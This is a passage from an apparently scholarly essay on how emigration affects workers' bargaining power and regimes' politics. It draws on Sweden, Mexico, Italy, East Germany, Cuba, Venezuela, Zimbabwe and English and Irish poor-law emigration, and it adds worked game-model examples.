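If the effect is real, it is most likely because relatives in America made it easier for workers to leave, which raised E in the game model. Swedish employers could fire, evict and blacklist union members, and a worker who could emigrate had less to fear. In 1906 the main employer in the town of Ljusne, who owned every building there and banned union organising, had leading activists fired after a clash with the local Social Democrats. More than a hundred workers left for America. In Stockholm, unions ran English classes and helped members emigrate.

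Other evidence fits this explanation. Places with strong ties to America sent more emigrants in years when the American economy was doing well relative to Sweden's, which suggests that people were comparing their prospects in the two countries. Farm wages also rose faster in counties with more emigration, though there were only 23 counties to compare. Although emigration brought more industrial jobs, labour-movement membership also rose as a share of industrial workers.

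The best sign that people in power made concessions comes from 1918, the year before Sweden introduced equal voting in local elections. Municipalities with more emigration already spent more on welfare, even though rich residents could still cast up to 40 votes each. Many of the people who controlled those budgets presumably also employed local workers. Karadja and Prawitz accept that something other than bargaining may have contributed to the higher spending.

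This mechanism works only if someone in power wants workers, as Swedish elites did. Landowners worried about a shortage of labour, and others about a shortage of conscripts. Most county governors said in 1882 that emigration was bad for the country, and in 1913 a public commission recommended reforms to persuade people to stay. But those who wanted people to stay did not necessarily want them to be independent. In a parliamentary debate in 1904, the minister of agriculture openly discussed whether farm plots bought with state help should be large enough to support a family, or small enough that the owner still had to work for someone else.

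Karadja and Prawitz also cite the economic historian Robert Margo, who studied Black schools in the American South. He concluded that the threat that Black families would leave limited how far local governments could discriminate against them. Most Black Southerners could not vote, so the threat probably worked because their labour was needed. This is about the most encouraging case for people without political rights, but it gives little reason to expect the same protection for people whose labour nobody needs.

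Emigration can even encourage employers to manage without workers. Swedish farms in places with more emigration used more draft horses, which pulled new labour-saving machinery. An employer has less reason to make lasting concessions to workers he expects to replace soon.

### When likely protesters leave

In Mexico, emigration seems to have weakened demands for reform. After the revolution, villages could petition for land from large estates, but petitioners risked violence from landowners while they waited for a decision. Many Mexicans left for the United States until the crash of 1929 largely closed that route. Sellars (2016) compared land redistribution in areas with high and low emigration before and after the crash. Reform lagged in high-emigration areas before 1929, and the pattern reversed after 1930.

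Sellars argues that people who can leave are less willing to take risks for change at home, and that this discourages their neighbours too. Suppose a petition needs the support of 20 of a village's 30 families, and 12 families don't sign because they expect to emigrate. The other 18 are too few to succeed, so they may not sign either. Then nobody petitions, including people who could never have left.

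Her comparison removes permanent differences between areas, but the Depression also sent Mexicans home from the United States while it stopped others from leaving. Frim-Abrams, in *Seminar Summary*, reports that Sellars linked the reforms of the 1930s partly to their return. The change may therefore reflect what the returning migrants did as well as the loss of a way out. According to the University of Oxford's summary, Sellars's later book covers Mexico from 1917 to 2000 and El Salvador from the 1960s to the 1980s, and finds more mobilization and land redistribution when leaving became harder. This evidence is broader, so a single coincidence in 1929 is less likely to explain all of it.

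Mexican landowners presumably needed workers as Swedish ones did, but emigration did not strengthen Mexican workers' position, perhaps because they were asking for land rather than higher wages. A landowner who paid higher wages gave up part of the value of a worker's labour, but he could lose his estate if a petition for land succeeded. In the game model, L could therefore be well below 1 even for a useful worker. Sellars says that some landowners encouraged emigration to keep their land.

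*Emigration and Political Contestation*, a study of many countries, finds that emigration reduces political violence at home by giving aggrieved citizens somewhere to go. Less violence is a benefit, but emigration also relieves the government of its angriest residents. A government that needed nobody's labour would get the same relief without worrying about a shortage of workers.

### Italy after 2008

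About 410,000 more Italians left than returned between 2008 and 2014, according to Platini, in *Why Emigration During the Great Recession Sustained Fertility Rates in Italy*. Anelli and Peri, in *Does Emigration Delay Political Change?*, used older emigration to predict which municipalities would lose the most people. In simplified form, their prediction is:

predicted emigration = sum over countries of (earlier emigrants from the town × pull of that country's economy)

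Two similar towns might each have had 1,000 emigrants abroad before the crisis, one town's in Germany and the other's in Spain. If Germany is hiring and Spain is not, the town with relatives in Germany should lose more people, whatever its politics.

In municipalities that lost more people for this reason, the share of young people, graduates and women among elected officials grew more slowly. Political participation was also lower, parties opposed to the status quo received fewer votes, and councils were more likely to be dismissed, which Anelli and Peri link to inefficiency or corruption. Bocconi University reports that local politicians across Italy were becoming younger and better educated in these years, so emigration slowed a change that was already under way.

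The main weakness is that old ties to Germany are not random. A town whose residents have relatives there may also sell goods there, so growth in the German economy could affect the town's politics through trade. Anelli and Peri show that their prediction is unrelated to earlier political and economic trends, which makes such an effect less likely but can't rule it out.

### Why Sweden and Italy point in different directions

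Time may be part of the explanation. In Sweden the estimated effect on the labour movement was close to zero in 1890 and 1895, more than twenty years after emigration took off, and became clear only in 1900. Anelli and Peri looked at the first few years. A study of Sweden in 1875 might not have found any gain either, although the labour movement barely existed then and had only 2,308 members even in 1890.

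The two countries may also have lost different kinds of people. Swedish emigrants were younger than the general population but otherwise similar to it. Karadja and Prawitz found that emigration increased labour movement membership even if they assumed that none of the emigrants would have joined had they stayed. When they assumed that all of the emigrants would have voted against the left, the effect on the left's vote fell by about half. Italian emigrants seem to have been less typical. Platini cites research finding that they were more career-oriented than others their age and less likely to have children.

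Cross-country research supports the idea that it matters who leaves. *Emigration and democracy* (Docquier, Lodigiani and colleagues, 2016) found that developing countries more open to emigration had higher democracy scores. An earlier version of the paper found that emigration and education each promote democracy, so the effect is positive when unskilled people leave. The overall effect of skilled emigration could go either way, because the country also loses some of its education.

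Docquier and colleagues got similar results from comparing countries with one another and from following them over time. The second method measures a small immediate effect, which then has to be converted into a long-run one. If a country keeps 80 per cent of its democracy score from one period to the next, an immediate gain of 0.1 points eventually grows to 0.5, which is 0.1/(1 − 0.8). But democratic governments also tend to let people leave, so some of the association may be due to democracy increasing emigration. National averages also can't show whether bargaining, money or ideas produced the change.

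Demand for labour is a third likely difference between Sweden and Italy. Sweden was industrialising during much of its mass emigration, and employers who lost workers had to compete for those who remained. Italy was in a deep recession, and an employer who is already laying people off has little reason to make concessions to keep workers. The economic effects also differed. Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz (2022), in *Mass migration and technological change*, used the same frost method and found more patents in Swedish municipalities with more emigration. Anelli, Basso and colleagues (2019), in *Youth drain, entrepreneurship and innovation*, found that emigration reduced the number of new firms in Italy.

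No study tests these explanations against each other by comparing the two countries directly. If demand for labour matters most, Italy is the better comparison for a country where machines do the work, because emigration from Italy removed possible reformers without making the remaining workers scarce enough to bargain.

### The voters left behind

Emigration can also change which parties the people who stay prefer. In *Emigration and radical right populism*, Dancygier, Dehdari and colleagues found that European regions losing people to emigration give more votes to the populist radical right. They also compared changes over time in Swedish voting precincts that lost more people with changes in those that lost fewer. Departures raised the radical right's vote share, and the Social Democrats lost the most, according to the University of Oslo's summary. Emigration a century earlier seems to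 have helped the Social Democrats.

They suggest that departures have this effect partly by changing who is left to vote and partly by changing the views of those who stay. Both mechanisms depend on elections, but not on the government wanting workers. The result is also weaker evidence about leaving a country than it first appears, because they count people who move within it. A young woman who moves from a Swedish village to Stockholm still pays taxes to the national government and can still vote in national elections.

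*Emigration as an electoral issue* criticizes this kind of research because regions losing people have many other things in common, and researchers can't control for all of them. It also objects that such studies assume residents notice emigration and vote differently because of it. Causation could run the other way too, since people may leave places where they dislike the politics. Docquier and Vasilakis (2024) test a version of this in *Migrants' Self-Selection and the Vicious Circle of Right-Wing Populism* by asking whether populism in a country changes how many people enter and leave it, and how skilled they are.

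### Money sent home

Emigrants often send money to their families. This money could make families less dependent on public jobs and handouts, so they feel freer to protest or vote against the government. It could also pay for the doctor or school that the government has failed to provide, leaving them less to protest about. Karadja and Prawitz cite earlier research that found both good and bad effects on political institutions.

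Sweden offers little evidence on the question. The money emigrants sent home was less than 1 per cent of Swedish GDP, compared with over 4 per cent in the poorest countries today, and there are no local figures. Some of it also bought tickets for relatives who then emigrated too.

Money that emigrants send home can weaken the threat to leave. In the game model, the government keeps 1 when a citizen leaves. If the money she sends home is worth R to the government, perhaps because her parents pay tax when they spend it, the government gets 1 + R and makes concessions only if L is above that. At L = 1.5, it would make concessions to keep a citizen who would send nothing, but would ignore a threat from one whose money was worth 0.6.

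The money an emigrant sends home can support a family even if their own government does not want workers, but it depends on an employer abroad who does. If machines replaced workers in the receiving country too, the emigrant might have no wages to send.

### Ideas carried back

People who move to a freer country may pass on what they learn there to people at home. Moldova was an unusual test of this after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, because some of its emigrants went to Russia and others to the more democratic countries of Western Europe. If two villages each lose 200 people, one to Moscow and the other to Rome, both lose workers and possibly some discontented voters, so any later difference in how they vote may come from where their emigrants went.

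Barsbai, Rapoport and colleagues found in *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy* (2017) that this emigration strongly affected Moldovan elections over the following decade and eventually helped bring down the last Communist government in Europe. They think information and political attitudes spread through migrants' contacts with home. But people choose where to go, and villages that already favoured the West may have sent more people there. Emigrants in Western Europe may also have earned more and sent more money home, which could explain part of the effect.

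Karadja and Prawitz looked for something similar in Sweden. They reasoned that if emigrants were passing on American attitudes, more Swedes at home should have joined organisations with strong American links, such as temperance lodges and independent churches. They found that emigration did not increase membership of either. This is an indirect test, since Swedes could admire American politics without joining these organisations.

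Ideas can spread whether or not a government needs its residents' work or taxes. Moldovans could act on those ideas because they could vote their government out. In a dictatorship, people would have to protest instead. Miller and Peters found that autocrats restrict emigration when most emigrants would go to democracies. A government that did not need its residents would lose less by doing this. It could also let people leave and forbid them to return, although they could still share ideas with people at home by telephone.

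### National concessions and unneeded residents

Comparisons within a country can miss the response that Turgot predicted, in which a national government treats everyone better because some people are leaving. Suppose emigration had led the Swedish parliament to introduce the same new pension in every municipality. Places with high and low emigration would have gained equally, and a comparison between them would show no effect. The reforms that the 1913 commission recommended were largely national.

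Emigration figures also leave out successful threats, because the people who made them stayed. The Swedish study comes closer than the others to measuring the threat to leave, because past emigration made it easier for others to leave.

Most importantly, every government in these studies still relied on its residents for work, taxes or soldiers. The Swedish estimates therefore can't show what would happen if a government needed almost nothing from them. Swedish records might allow a partial test. If bargaining explains the higher welfare spending of 1918, emigration should have raised that spending less in municipalities where large landowners had already replaced most of their workers with machines.

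## Case histories of regimes that lost many citizens

The Swedish and Italian studies compare towns under the same national government, so they provide little evidence of what that government wanted. Rulers' own orders can provide better evidence. In process tracing, researchers use such records to follow a single case and check whether each event led to the next. The method suits East Germany unusually well because its officials wrote down whom they let out and why. The evidence on Cuba, Venezuela and Zimbabwe is thinner.

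### Whom East Germany let go

East Germany at first let people leave freely, partly to rid itself of what it called "fascist remnants". Between 1949 and 1961 it lost 2.7 million people, about 15 per cent of its original population, and they were disproportionately young and well educated. Planners warned that the losses endangered industry. The Berlin Wall ended the mass departures, but some people could still leave legally. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023) report in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* that the government authorised about 25,000 departures a year between 1962 and 1988, more than five times the number of people who left illegally.

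The government chose these people fairly carefully. In 1976 the interior minister said privately that people with a hostile attitude, along with "criminal and asocial elements", should be allowed to go if they kept asking. Under a secret directive of 1977, officials had to consider whether an applicant's motives were genuine, whether attempts to discipline him had worked, and whether his departure would encourage others to apply. Erich Mielke, who headed the secret police, the Stasi, saw no point in keeping dissidents in prison. "We have so many political prisoners, and they are eating our food," he told his colleagues. He was applying the surplus calculation to people who produced nothing the state wanted and cost it money to guard and feed.

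Michel and colleagues tested whether officials followed this policy. They drew 540 application files at random from an East Berlin archive covering the 1980s and recorded who applied, what the applicant had done and how the government responded. People who had actively opposed the government were more likely to get permission to leave, especially if they had opposed it in several ways or in ways that threatened it more. Pensioners were also more likely to get permission, and professionals were less likely. In one file, an official refused a medical worker, saying that losing a doctor or nurse would harm the sick.

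These files are better evidence than a list of famous exiles because they include people whom the government refused. A list of emigrants can't show whether dissidents were more likely to be let out or just more likely to apply. But the files come from only one city, the most politically sensitive one. Many applicants also knew that troublemakers had a better chance of being let out, so some of them probably staged the opposition that officials rewarded.

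The government tried to discourage such people by punishing applicants with surveillance, dismissal from their jobs and sometimes prison. Michel and colleagues found that it was harder on active opponents. Suppose leaving is worth 0.9 to a committed dissident and 0.3 to her neighbour, who mostly wants a better car. If the punishment for applying reduces each one's gain by 0.5, the dissident still gains 0.4 by leaving, but the neighbour would lose 0.2 and stays at home. The government loses the person it wanted to lose, keeps a worker, and learns who is unhappy enough to put up with the punishment.

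Michel and colleagues classify about 82 per cent of autocracies as having selective borders, which let some people leave and stop others. Few of these governments, however, have opened their files.

### Why a ruler may prefer some exit

Gehlbach's bargaining model shows why closing the border and forbidding protest might not be best for rulers. In the earlier example, where each side would get 0.2 from a departure, organising was worthwhile for the citizens only if its burden was less than 0.3. Suppose the burden is 0.35, so they don't organise, and the leaders keep 0.8.

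Now the leaders close the border, and the citizens' payoff from leaving falls to 0. Citizens who did not organise would get nothing. Organised citizens would get 0.4, which is more than the 0.35 it costs them to organise, so they organise. The leaders end up with 0.6 instead of 0.8, because people who had been willing to accept a poor deal now have a reason to fight it.

Gehlbach concludes that leaders always want to suppress voice but only sometimes want to suppress exit, because making protest harder doesn't have the drawback for them that restricting exit does. The citizens in his model are all alike, so none of them leave. East Germany's leaders could do better than the leaders in the model by closing the border to most people and opening it for those most likely to organise the rest.

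### The wave of 1984

In 1983 East Germany was close to bankruptcy. West Germany lent it two billion marks on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, was also pressing East Germany to make humanitarian concessions. Residents who wanted to leave had been asking for years, but the government relaxed its border mainly because of pressure from West Germany and the Soviet Union.

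The government used the occasion to clear out its opponents, and 74,000 people left in 1984, more than twice the usual number. The secret police intended the departures to weaken opposition groups, and the historian Ehrhart Neubert, whom Michel and colleagues quote, writes that they hit those groups hard and left some unable to act for a time.

But the government also lost people it needed. In the first half of 1983, about 40 per cent of emigrants were pensioners. A year later, pensioners and former prisoners each made up less than 10 per cent, and three-quarters of emigrants were of working age. Applications multiplied because the friends and relatives of those who left now knew how to leave too. An internal report estimated that every permitted exit led to "as a rule, one or two new applicants".

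That rule of thumb implies a limit to how far a government can use emigration to get rid of discontent. Officials had approved 38 per cent of the applications in the East Berlin archive that were open in 1984. At that rate, if each departure produced 1.5 new applicants, 1,000 departures would lead to 570 more, then about 325, and so on, for a total of roughly 2,300. If officials approved more than two-thirds of applications, each round of departures would be larger than the last. The government could keep the numbers down only by refusing most applicants, which made those people angrier. It cut approvals and began a press campaign against emigration, but the number of people involved in illegal border crossings still rose from about 5,000 a year before the wave to more than 13,000 afterwards.

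### Leavers and stayers in 1989

For most of East Germany's history, emigration weakened protest, as Hirschman's theory predicted. Dissent was riskier there than in Poland, partly because East Germany had no institution like the Polish Catholic Church to shelter it. Anyone who reached West Germany also automatically became a citizen there. In 1989, tens of thousands left through Hungary while crowds protested at home. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) accepted that emigration and protest had reinforced each other that year. He credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist at Leipzig, with pointing out that this contradicted his model.

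He explained this partly by what people learned from the departures. When the government could no longer stop people from leaving, its remaining citizens saw what he called a "novel, serious, and general decline in state authority". If it couldn't guard its border, it might not be able to guard the streets either. People also learned how unhappy their neighbours were, which few said openly. The departures also upset people who were attached to the country, and some of them joined the protests because so many others were giving up on it.

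The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared departures and protest across East German counties. In Gehlbach's summary of this research, exit and voice could grow together until too few people remained to protest. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 discontented residents, 2 per cent dare to protest when nobody has left, a crowd of 20. If 100 leave and this emboldens 20 per cent of the remaining 900 to protest, the crowd grows to 180. If 600 leave, the crowd is only 120, even if 30 per cent of those remaining protest. In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006), Pfaff builds a broader theory of how departures affect collective action.

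Michel and colleagues, however, cite other county-level research suggesting that places with more emigration during the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989. Both findings can be true if a steady loss of activists weakens protest while a sudden rush for the border sets it off. Still, the second finding means that emigration had worked as a safety valve up to a point.

A rival explanation is that repression angered people into protesting. In *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, Steinert and Dworschak (2022) found that protests began earlier in counties where the state had imprisoned more residents for political reasons, even after allowing for how many dissidents the Stasi was watching. But the effect of imprisonment is hard to separate from that of exit. Michel and colleagues cite estimates that 40 to 75 per cent of East Germany's 110,000 political prisoners between 1960 and 1989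 faced charges that included trying to emigrate. Counties with many political prisoners were therefore often ones where many people had tried to leave.

The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig drew more than 300,000 people at their peak on 6 November, according to the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, and the Wall fell a few days later. Some demonstrators had shouted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". Activists told Hirschman in 1992 that the second slogan had also meant something like "You won't get rid of us".

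The second slogan reverses the theory of exit, because the protesters were promising to stay rather than threatening to leave. Erich Honecker, the party leader, had said that he would not shed a single tear for those who wanted to leave. A ruler who means this will not give way to a threat to leave, but he might give way to a promise to stay. In the game model, a resident whom the government would rather lose harms it by staying, but she wins concessions only if her protests would add enough to that harm. In Leipzig, the people who stayed protested on thirteen Mondays in a row.

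On 9 November the leaders were still trying to choose who left. They announced freer travel but meant to require a slow application for a passport and foreign currency. Crowds went to the Wall that night, mistakenly believing it was already open. At one crossing, a commander's superiors told him to find the more aggressive people and let them through with a special stamp that would stop them from coming back. Those people would have thought they were only visiting the West.

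Honecker had fallen by then, and the leaders who replaced him called the exodus "tormenting". Gehlbach suggests that this change may have encouraged people to organise, since their new leaders minded losing them. If so, the government came to value its residents more within weeks, although their skills and taxes had changed little. By December it was negotiating with the opposition. It soon agreed to free elections, and the state ceased to exist in October 1990.

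The 1977 directive and the East German leaders' own words show that they used emigration to remove opponents, and the demonstrators' slogans show that they were responding to the departures. The records don't establish how much the exodus mattered compared with the Soviet Union's refusal to intervene. The case also doesn't show that emigration improves a government, since East Germany's rulers negotiated only when they could neither keep people in nor clear the streets.

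### Cuba in 1980

During the Mariel boatlift of 1980, Cubans left for the United States from the port of Mariel, near Havana. Michel and colleagues argue that Fidel Castro's government kept tight control over who left, although the boatlift looked chaotic. The government sent out several thousand current and former political prisoners and about 10,000 people who had occupied the Peruvian embassy. Ordinary Cubans could apply only if a relative came from the United States to fetch them, which favoured families with ties to Castro's enemies abroad. Officials still examined applicants for weeks.

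As in East Germany, the government punished people who asked to leave. It organised "acts of repudiation", in which crowds beat applicants and threw eggs at them. One man, then a child, remembers his teacher telling the class to vandalise the homes of people who wanted to leave.

Cuba also sent away some criminals, mentally ill people and chronically sick people, apparently so that the United States would pay for their care. This resembles a town that uses zoning to keep out poor households, except that Cuba was removing people who already lived there. Dissidents and the chronically sick left on the same boats, but the government had different reasons for sending them. A dissident engineer might have been a net contributor whom the government gave up for political gain, while a sick man's departure saved it money.

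The idea that a government lets discontented people leave to lower the pressure at home is usually called the safety-valve thesis. The political scientist Kelly Greenhill has studied a different motive. In what she calls coercive engineered migration, a government creates or threatens a flow of migrants to extract something from another state.

A government that only wants to be rid of people should hope for a country that takes them gladly. One that uses them as leverage needs a country that would rather not have them, because a threat to send migrants is worthless against a state that welcomes them all. The same boatload can serve both purposes if the receiving state would accept some of the passengers but fears that more will follow. The selection of emigrants at Mariel fits the safety valve and the shifting of welfare costs well. To show coercion as well, one would need evidence of what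 Cuba demanded in return and whether it timed the boats to get it. In 1983 the receiving state applied the pressure, when West Germany used its money to make East Germany let people out.

Exiles can fight their old government from abroad. Cuban exiles have had American help for more than sixty years, including weapons for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, but the government has survived. Michel and colleagues conclude that opponents are usually less dangerous abroad than at home. The Cuban record fits that view, but nobody can observe what the same people would have done had they stayed.

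### Venezuela and Zimbabwe

Venezuela ought to be the most informative case, because its government has long relied mainly on oil revenue and millions of people have left. Michel and colleagues write that the departure of opponents has significantly stabilised regimes including those of Venezuela and Zimbabwe, but their own test covers only East Germany.

Emigration can give a government a majority even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, of whom 55 per cent oppose the government. Two million emigrate, 80 per cent of them opponents, and can't vote from abroad. The opposition falls from 5.5 million to 3.9 million and the government's supporters from 4.5 million to 4.1 million, so the government now has the support of 51 per cent of the remaining voters. It gains less if emigrants can still vote, campaign or pay for a campaign. Hoffmann, drawing on migration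 from Latin America, argues that Hirschman wrongly assumed that people who leave a country give up their voice in it.

This arithmetic makes the stabilising effect possible, but a government that survives mass emigration may have survived for other reasons, such as a loyal army or a divided opposition. Oil makes Venezuela harder to interpret. An oil-funded government loses little revenue when a teacher leaves, so it has little financial reason to win her back, and its failure to do so would fit the theory. But a government whose economy is collapsing may also fail to keep people because it has nothing to offer them. Evidence on whether the government tried harder to keep its oil engineers than its teachers would help separate these explanations. East Germany's files allow that kind of comparison between doctors and pensioners. In Venezuela, the government's survival after people left does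 not show that their leaving helped it survive.

Glaeser and Shleifer used the Curley effect, in which a leader stays in power by driving opposing voters away, to explain Robert Mugabe's treatment of Zimbabwe's white farmers. The farmers pose one problem for the theory, and the professionals who left later pose another. White Zimbabweans were a tiny part of the electorate, so their departure alone could hardly have changed an election. Their land was worth far more to a ruler than their missing votes. Adam Smith observed that a landowner can't take his estate with him. A government that seizes a farm can give it to its supporters. It loses the farmer's skill and taxes, but it may value the new owners' gratitude more. On this reading, the farmers were closer to exiles stripped of their property than to the English voters of Boston.

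Professionals who supported the opposition fit the Curley effect better. Their departure would have removed opposition votes along with skills and incomes the country needed, helping the ruling party while making Zimbabwe poorer. But calling this a strategy requires evidence of intent, such as the written directive that exists for East Germany. An exodus of opponents during an economic crisis could look the same whether the rulers planned it, welcomed it or merely tolerated it.

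### When absent citizens are worth more

East Germany got little from the people who left, because few of them could return and they had few economic links with home. Many poorer autocracies benefit more from emigrants, who send back foreign currency that the government may badly need.

Suppose a clerk pays $900 a year in tax and receives $800 in government services, so the government gains $100 a year from her. She then moves abroad and sends her parents $2,000 a year. If the government collects 15 per cent of that when they spend it, it gains $300 a year. The government would therefore be $200 a year better off if she carried out a threat to leave.

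A government that benefits from the money emigrants send home has reason to let people leave but not to exile them, since it wants them to stay attached to their families. It might even prefer that their parents stay behind, because the money would stop if they followed. Emigrants can therefore threaten to stop sending money, a threat that residents lack. But it is awkward to use, because their own parents would suffer before anyone in government did.

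A government can get rid of its critics by letting them leave only if another country will take them in. West Germany admitted East Germans automatically, so the East German government could do this with almost anyone. Cuba needed emigrants' relatives in the United States to come for them by boat. A government with nowhere to send its critics has to buy them off, imprison them or put up with them.

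It also depends on whose work the government needs, which is why East German officials let pensioners go but held on to doctors.

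## Historical records of removing paupers and convicts

From 1601 every English parish had to tax its property owners to support people who could not support themselves. A pauper was someone who lived on this relief. Taxpayers could look up what a pauper cost them in the parish accounts, so they knew fairly exactly what they would save if he left, whereas East German officials had to guess what a doctor or a dissident was worth to the state.

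### Who belonged to a parish

The *Poor Relief Act 1662* gave everyone a place of settlement, the one parish that had to support him if he became poor. When a newcomer rented a home worth less than £10 a year, parish officers had forty days to complain to a magistrate. Two magistrates could then send him back to the parish where he was last settled if they thought him "likely to be chargeable", meaning likely to need relief. He could stay if he gave security against the cost, and he could appeal. If he was removed and came back, a magistrate could send him to a house of correction or a workhouse.

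A removed pauper's old parish had to take him, and a magistrate could have its officers indicted if they refused. Every parish therefore had somewhere to send people it didn't want, but it also had to accept people other parishes didn't want.

In March 1792 magistrates ordered Ephraim Hunwick, a labourer, and his wife of less than three months to leave Earls Colne in Essex for the next parish, because they thought the couple were likely to need relief. The economic historian George Boyer concludes that parishes used the power of removal selectively, against single women, older workers and men with large families.

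Later laws let people gain a new settlement, for example through marriage, an apprenticeship or a year's regular employment. Some employers therefore hired people for 364 days. From 1697 a migrant could also carry a certificate from his home parish, which protected him from removal until he asked for relief. According to London Lives' *Settlement*, a certificate cost about two shillings, and the home parish usually paid. The parish could benefit, because the migrant might support himself elsewhere or gain a settlement there, after which his old parish would owe him nothing.

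The 1662 Act made a similar arrangement for harvest workers. They could work in another parish if they carried a certificate, but the work did not give them settlement there, and magistrates could send them home if they fell sick. The parish got their labour without having to support them, as the Gulf states do with workers on temporary permits.

In 1795 Parliament barred parishes from removing anyone who had not applied for relief, so officials could no longer expel someone because he might one day cost the parish more than he paid. But a migrant who fell ill now had a reason not to ask for help, since asking could get him removed.

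### What a removal cost

In 1792 the London parish of St Botolph Aldgate spent £4 7s 6d on sending a Mrs Dymock to Cambridgeshire. Such costs kept the numbers down. The parish had about 13,000 residents, but in mid-century its officers formally examined only ten to fifteen people a year about their settlement, and did not remove all of them. London Lives cites an estimate that English parishes spent between 2.3 and 5.3 per cent of their poor-relief money on removals over the century. These figures make Adam Smith's claim that nearly every poor man of forty had felt "most cruelly oppressed" by settlement law look exaggerated, although the law may also have deterred people from moving at all.

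A lawsuit over a removal could cost a parish far more than supporting the pauper. *Badging the Poor* describes the case of Withers, whom the parish of Walcot in Bath sent to Clerkenwell in London. A court ruled the removal illegal on a technicality. Clerkenwell could charge Walcot for his upkeep until he was well enough to travel back, so it gave him a generous five shillings a week. Walcot's ratepayers also paid £500 in legal costs, enough to support him at that rate for 38 years.

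Settlement also gave paupers some power. In 1758 Hannah Rumbell wrote to St Dionis Backchurch, a London parish, asking for relief, and many other paupers wrote similar letters to distant home parishes. If a parish refused, the writer might return, and the parish would have to support her anyway. Paupers could therefore bargain by threatening to return, much as the demonstrators in Leipzig promised to stay. This worked only because the parish had a duty to them that it could not escape by ignoring them.

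### Paying for passages to Canada

Removal within England only moved the cost of supporting paupers from one set of ratepayers to another, but emigration could end it. Under the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, ratepayers could raise or borrow up to half a year's normal poor rate to send willing paupers abroad. This was not quite exile, because the emigrants chose to go, but anyone who later returned had to repay the money, which made it expensive to come back.

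In the Northamptonshire village of Eydon, sixteen ratepayers considered whether to send Ann Willoughby and her family to join her husband in Canada. Keeping them in the workhouse would cost £41 13s 4d a year, while the journey would cost a single payment of £62 10s. The ratepayers would recover their money in eighteen months, apart from interest on the loan, and they agreed to pay. In Norfolk, three local farmers signed for a £200 emigration loan in 1836, according to Norfolk Record Office's *Pauper Emigration from the Parish of Guestwick in the 1830s* (2024).

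*Pauper Emigration under the New Poor law* gives the national figures. Parishes had sent only 320 people abroad by the time of the Poor Law Commissioners' first report in 1835. Over the following year they sent 5,241, almost three-quarters of them from Norfolk and Suffolk, at an average of about £5 8s each. The number then fell to 1,112. By 1899 the total had reached about 36,000.

In 1843 the politician Charles Buller attacked British emigration policy as "shovelling out paupers" to die out of their betters' sight. Howells (2000), in *Emigration and the New Poor Law*, rejects that description of the Norfolk emigrants of 1836. He argues that parish officers helped people emigrate because they were good labourers, and that the officers meant to benefit both the emigrants and those who stayed. If he is right, these parishes paid for capable workers to leave when they had no work for them.

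The colonies preferred capable workers too. The British commissioners who ran the main colonial schemes gave free passages to labourers and servants under forty who were fit and of good character, but excluded workhouse inmates. They relaxed this rule in 1848 to send orphans to Australia. Most were girls, whom the colonies wanted because men greatly outnumbered women there. Irish workhouses sent 2,219 girls in the first year.

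### Lord Lansdowne's estate

Ireland had no poor rate until 1838. In 1831, the proposer of a bill to fund emigration from English parishes admitted, according to Hansard, that this provision could not extend to Ireland, which had "no parish officers, and no parochial rates". An Irish landlord might still have wanted tenants off his land, but he had no legal duty to feed them if they became destitute.

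By the end of the famine, an Irish landlord had to help pay for the paupers on his estate. W. S. Trench, the agent for Lord Lansdowne's estate at Kenmare in County Kerry, gave the costs in a memoir transcribed by Ireland Genealogy Projects. About 3,000 paupers from the estate were receiving relief in early 1850. Supporting them would cost at least £5 each, or £15,000 a year, but the estate's land there was valued at barely £10,000 a year. The poor rate had to be paid before the rent, so Lansdowne could expect no rent for years. Trench calculated that sending all of them to America would cost £13,000 to £14,000, less than supporting them for one year.

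Until then, public grants and taxes raised elsewhere had kept these people alive, and Trench warned that this could not go on. In the game model, L was already negative for whoever was paying. Lansdowne's own reason to want them gone became urgent when he was about to have to pay for them himself. He could not save the money by neglecting them, because the law fixed his liability.

Lansdowne advanced £8,000. Trench generally required people to enter the workhouse before he would pay their fare, so many entered to leave the country. Trench, who was defending his own scheme, says that 3,500 people left in little more than a year, all willingly and without evictions. The local priest opposed the scheme, and the nationalist O'Donovan Rossa wrote verses accusing Trench of persecuting tenants. People also had little freedom to refuse, since by Trench's own account paupers were dying in the workhouse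 nearly as fast as others had earlier died of starvation.

timeline.ie's *Assisted Emigration from Ireland* suggests how much the famine changed what people would accept. Tenants on the Irish Crown estates refused an offer of paid passages in 1836, then petitioned for the same help in 1847. On one of these estates, Ballykilcline in County Roscommon, the Crown spent about £2,460 on sending 366 people to New York.

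The Irish cases fit the hypothesis that people welcome departures when the law makes them pay to support those who stay. They don't prove it, because the famine ruined tenants and landlords within a few years of the new law. A better test would compare neighbouring estates with equally poor tenants but different poor rates, to see whether landlords facing higher rates paid for more passages.

The places that received the emigrants had different interests. The British emigration agent in New Brunswick accused another Irish landlord, Sir Robert Gore Booth, of sending out the "helpless and infirm to the detriment of the colony".

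### Workers wanted at harvest

Employers sometimes wanted the poor to stay, even when they were helping to pay for their relief. In southern and eastern England, farmers needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. Boyer argues that the large farmers who dominated parish meetings used poor relief to keep workers nearby between harvests. They laid men off in winter and left the parish to feed them, so shopkeepers, craftsmen and small family farmers helped support the large farmers' workers.

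Suppose a labourer's winter relief costs the parish £8, of which the farmer who usually employs him pays £2 through the poor rate. If his harvest work is worth £5 more to the farmer than his wages, the farmer gains £3 a year by keeping him in the parish, while the other ratepayers lose £6. The parish as a whole would be £3 better off without him, but it will not pay for his passage if the farmer controls the vote.

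In Norfolk and Suffolk, farmers at first led the emigration schemes. Clarke reports in *The Song of the Emigrant Ship*, drawing on research by the historian Anne Digby, that the farmers had turned against the schemes by 1837. They were willing to lose a few good labourers if this persuaded worse ones to follow, but they feared that too many of the best would go. That year they caused the collapse of a scheme to send thirty farm families to New South Wales, although the colony's government was paying for it.

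Farmers also found more work for labourers to keep them from leaving, and many then lost their eagerness to go. The theory of exit predicts this. These labourers were among the poorest people in England, but they won concessions because farmers needed them for a few weeks a year. Resident full-time workers supplied only about half the harvest labour, and few Irish or Scottish harvesters came to East Anglia. The concessions did not last everywhere. In one Suffolk district, heavy emigration led farmers to take on more workers, but unemployment returned with the farming depression of the 1840s.

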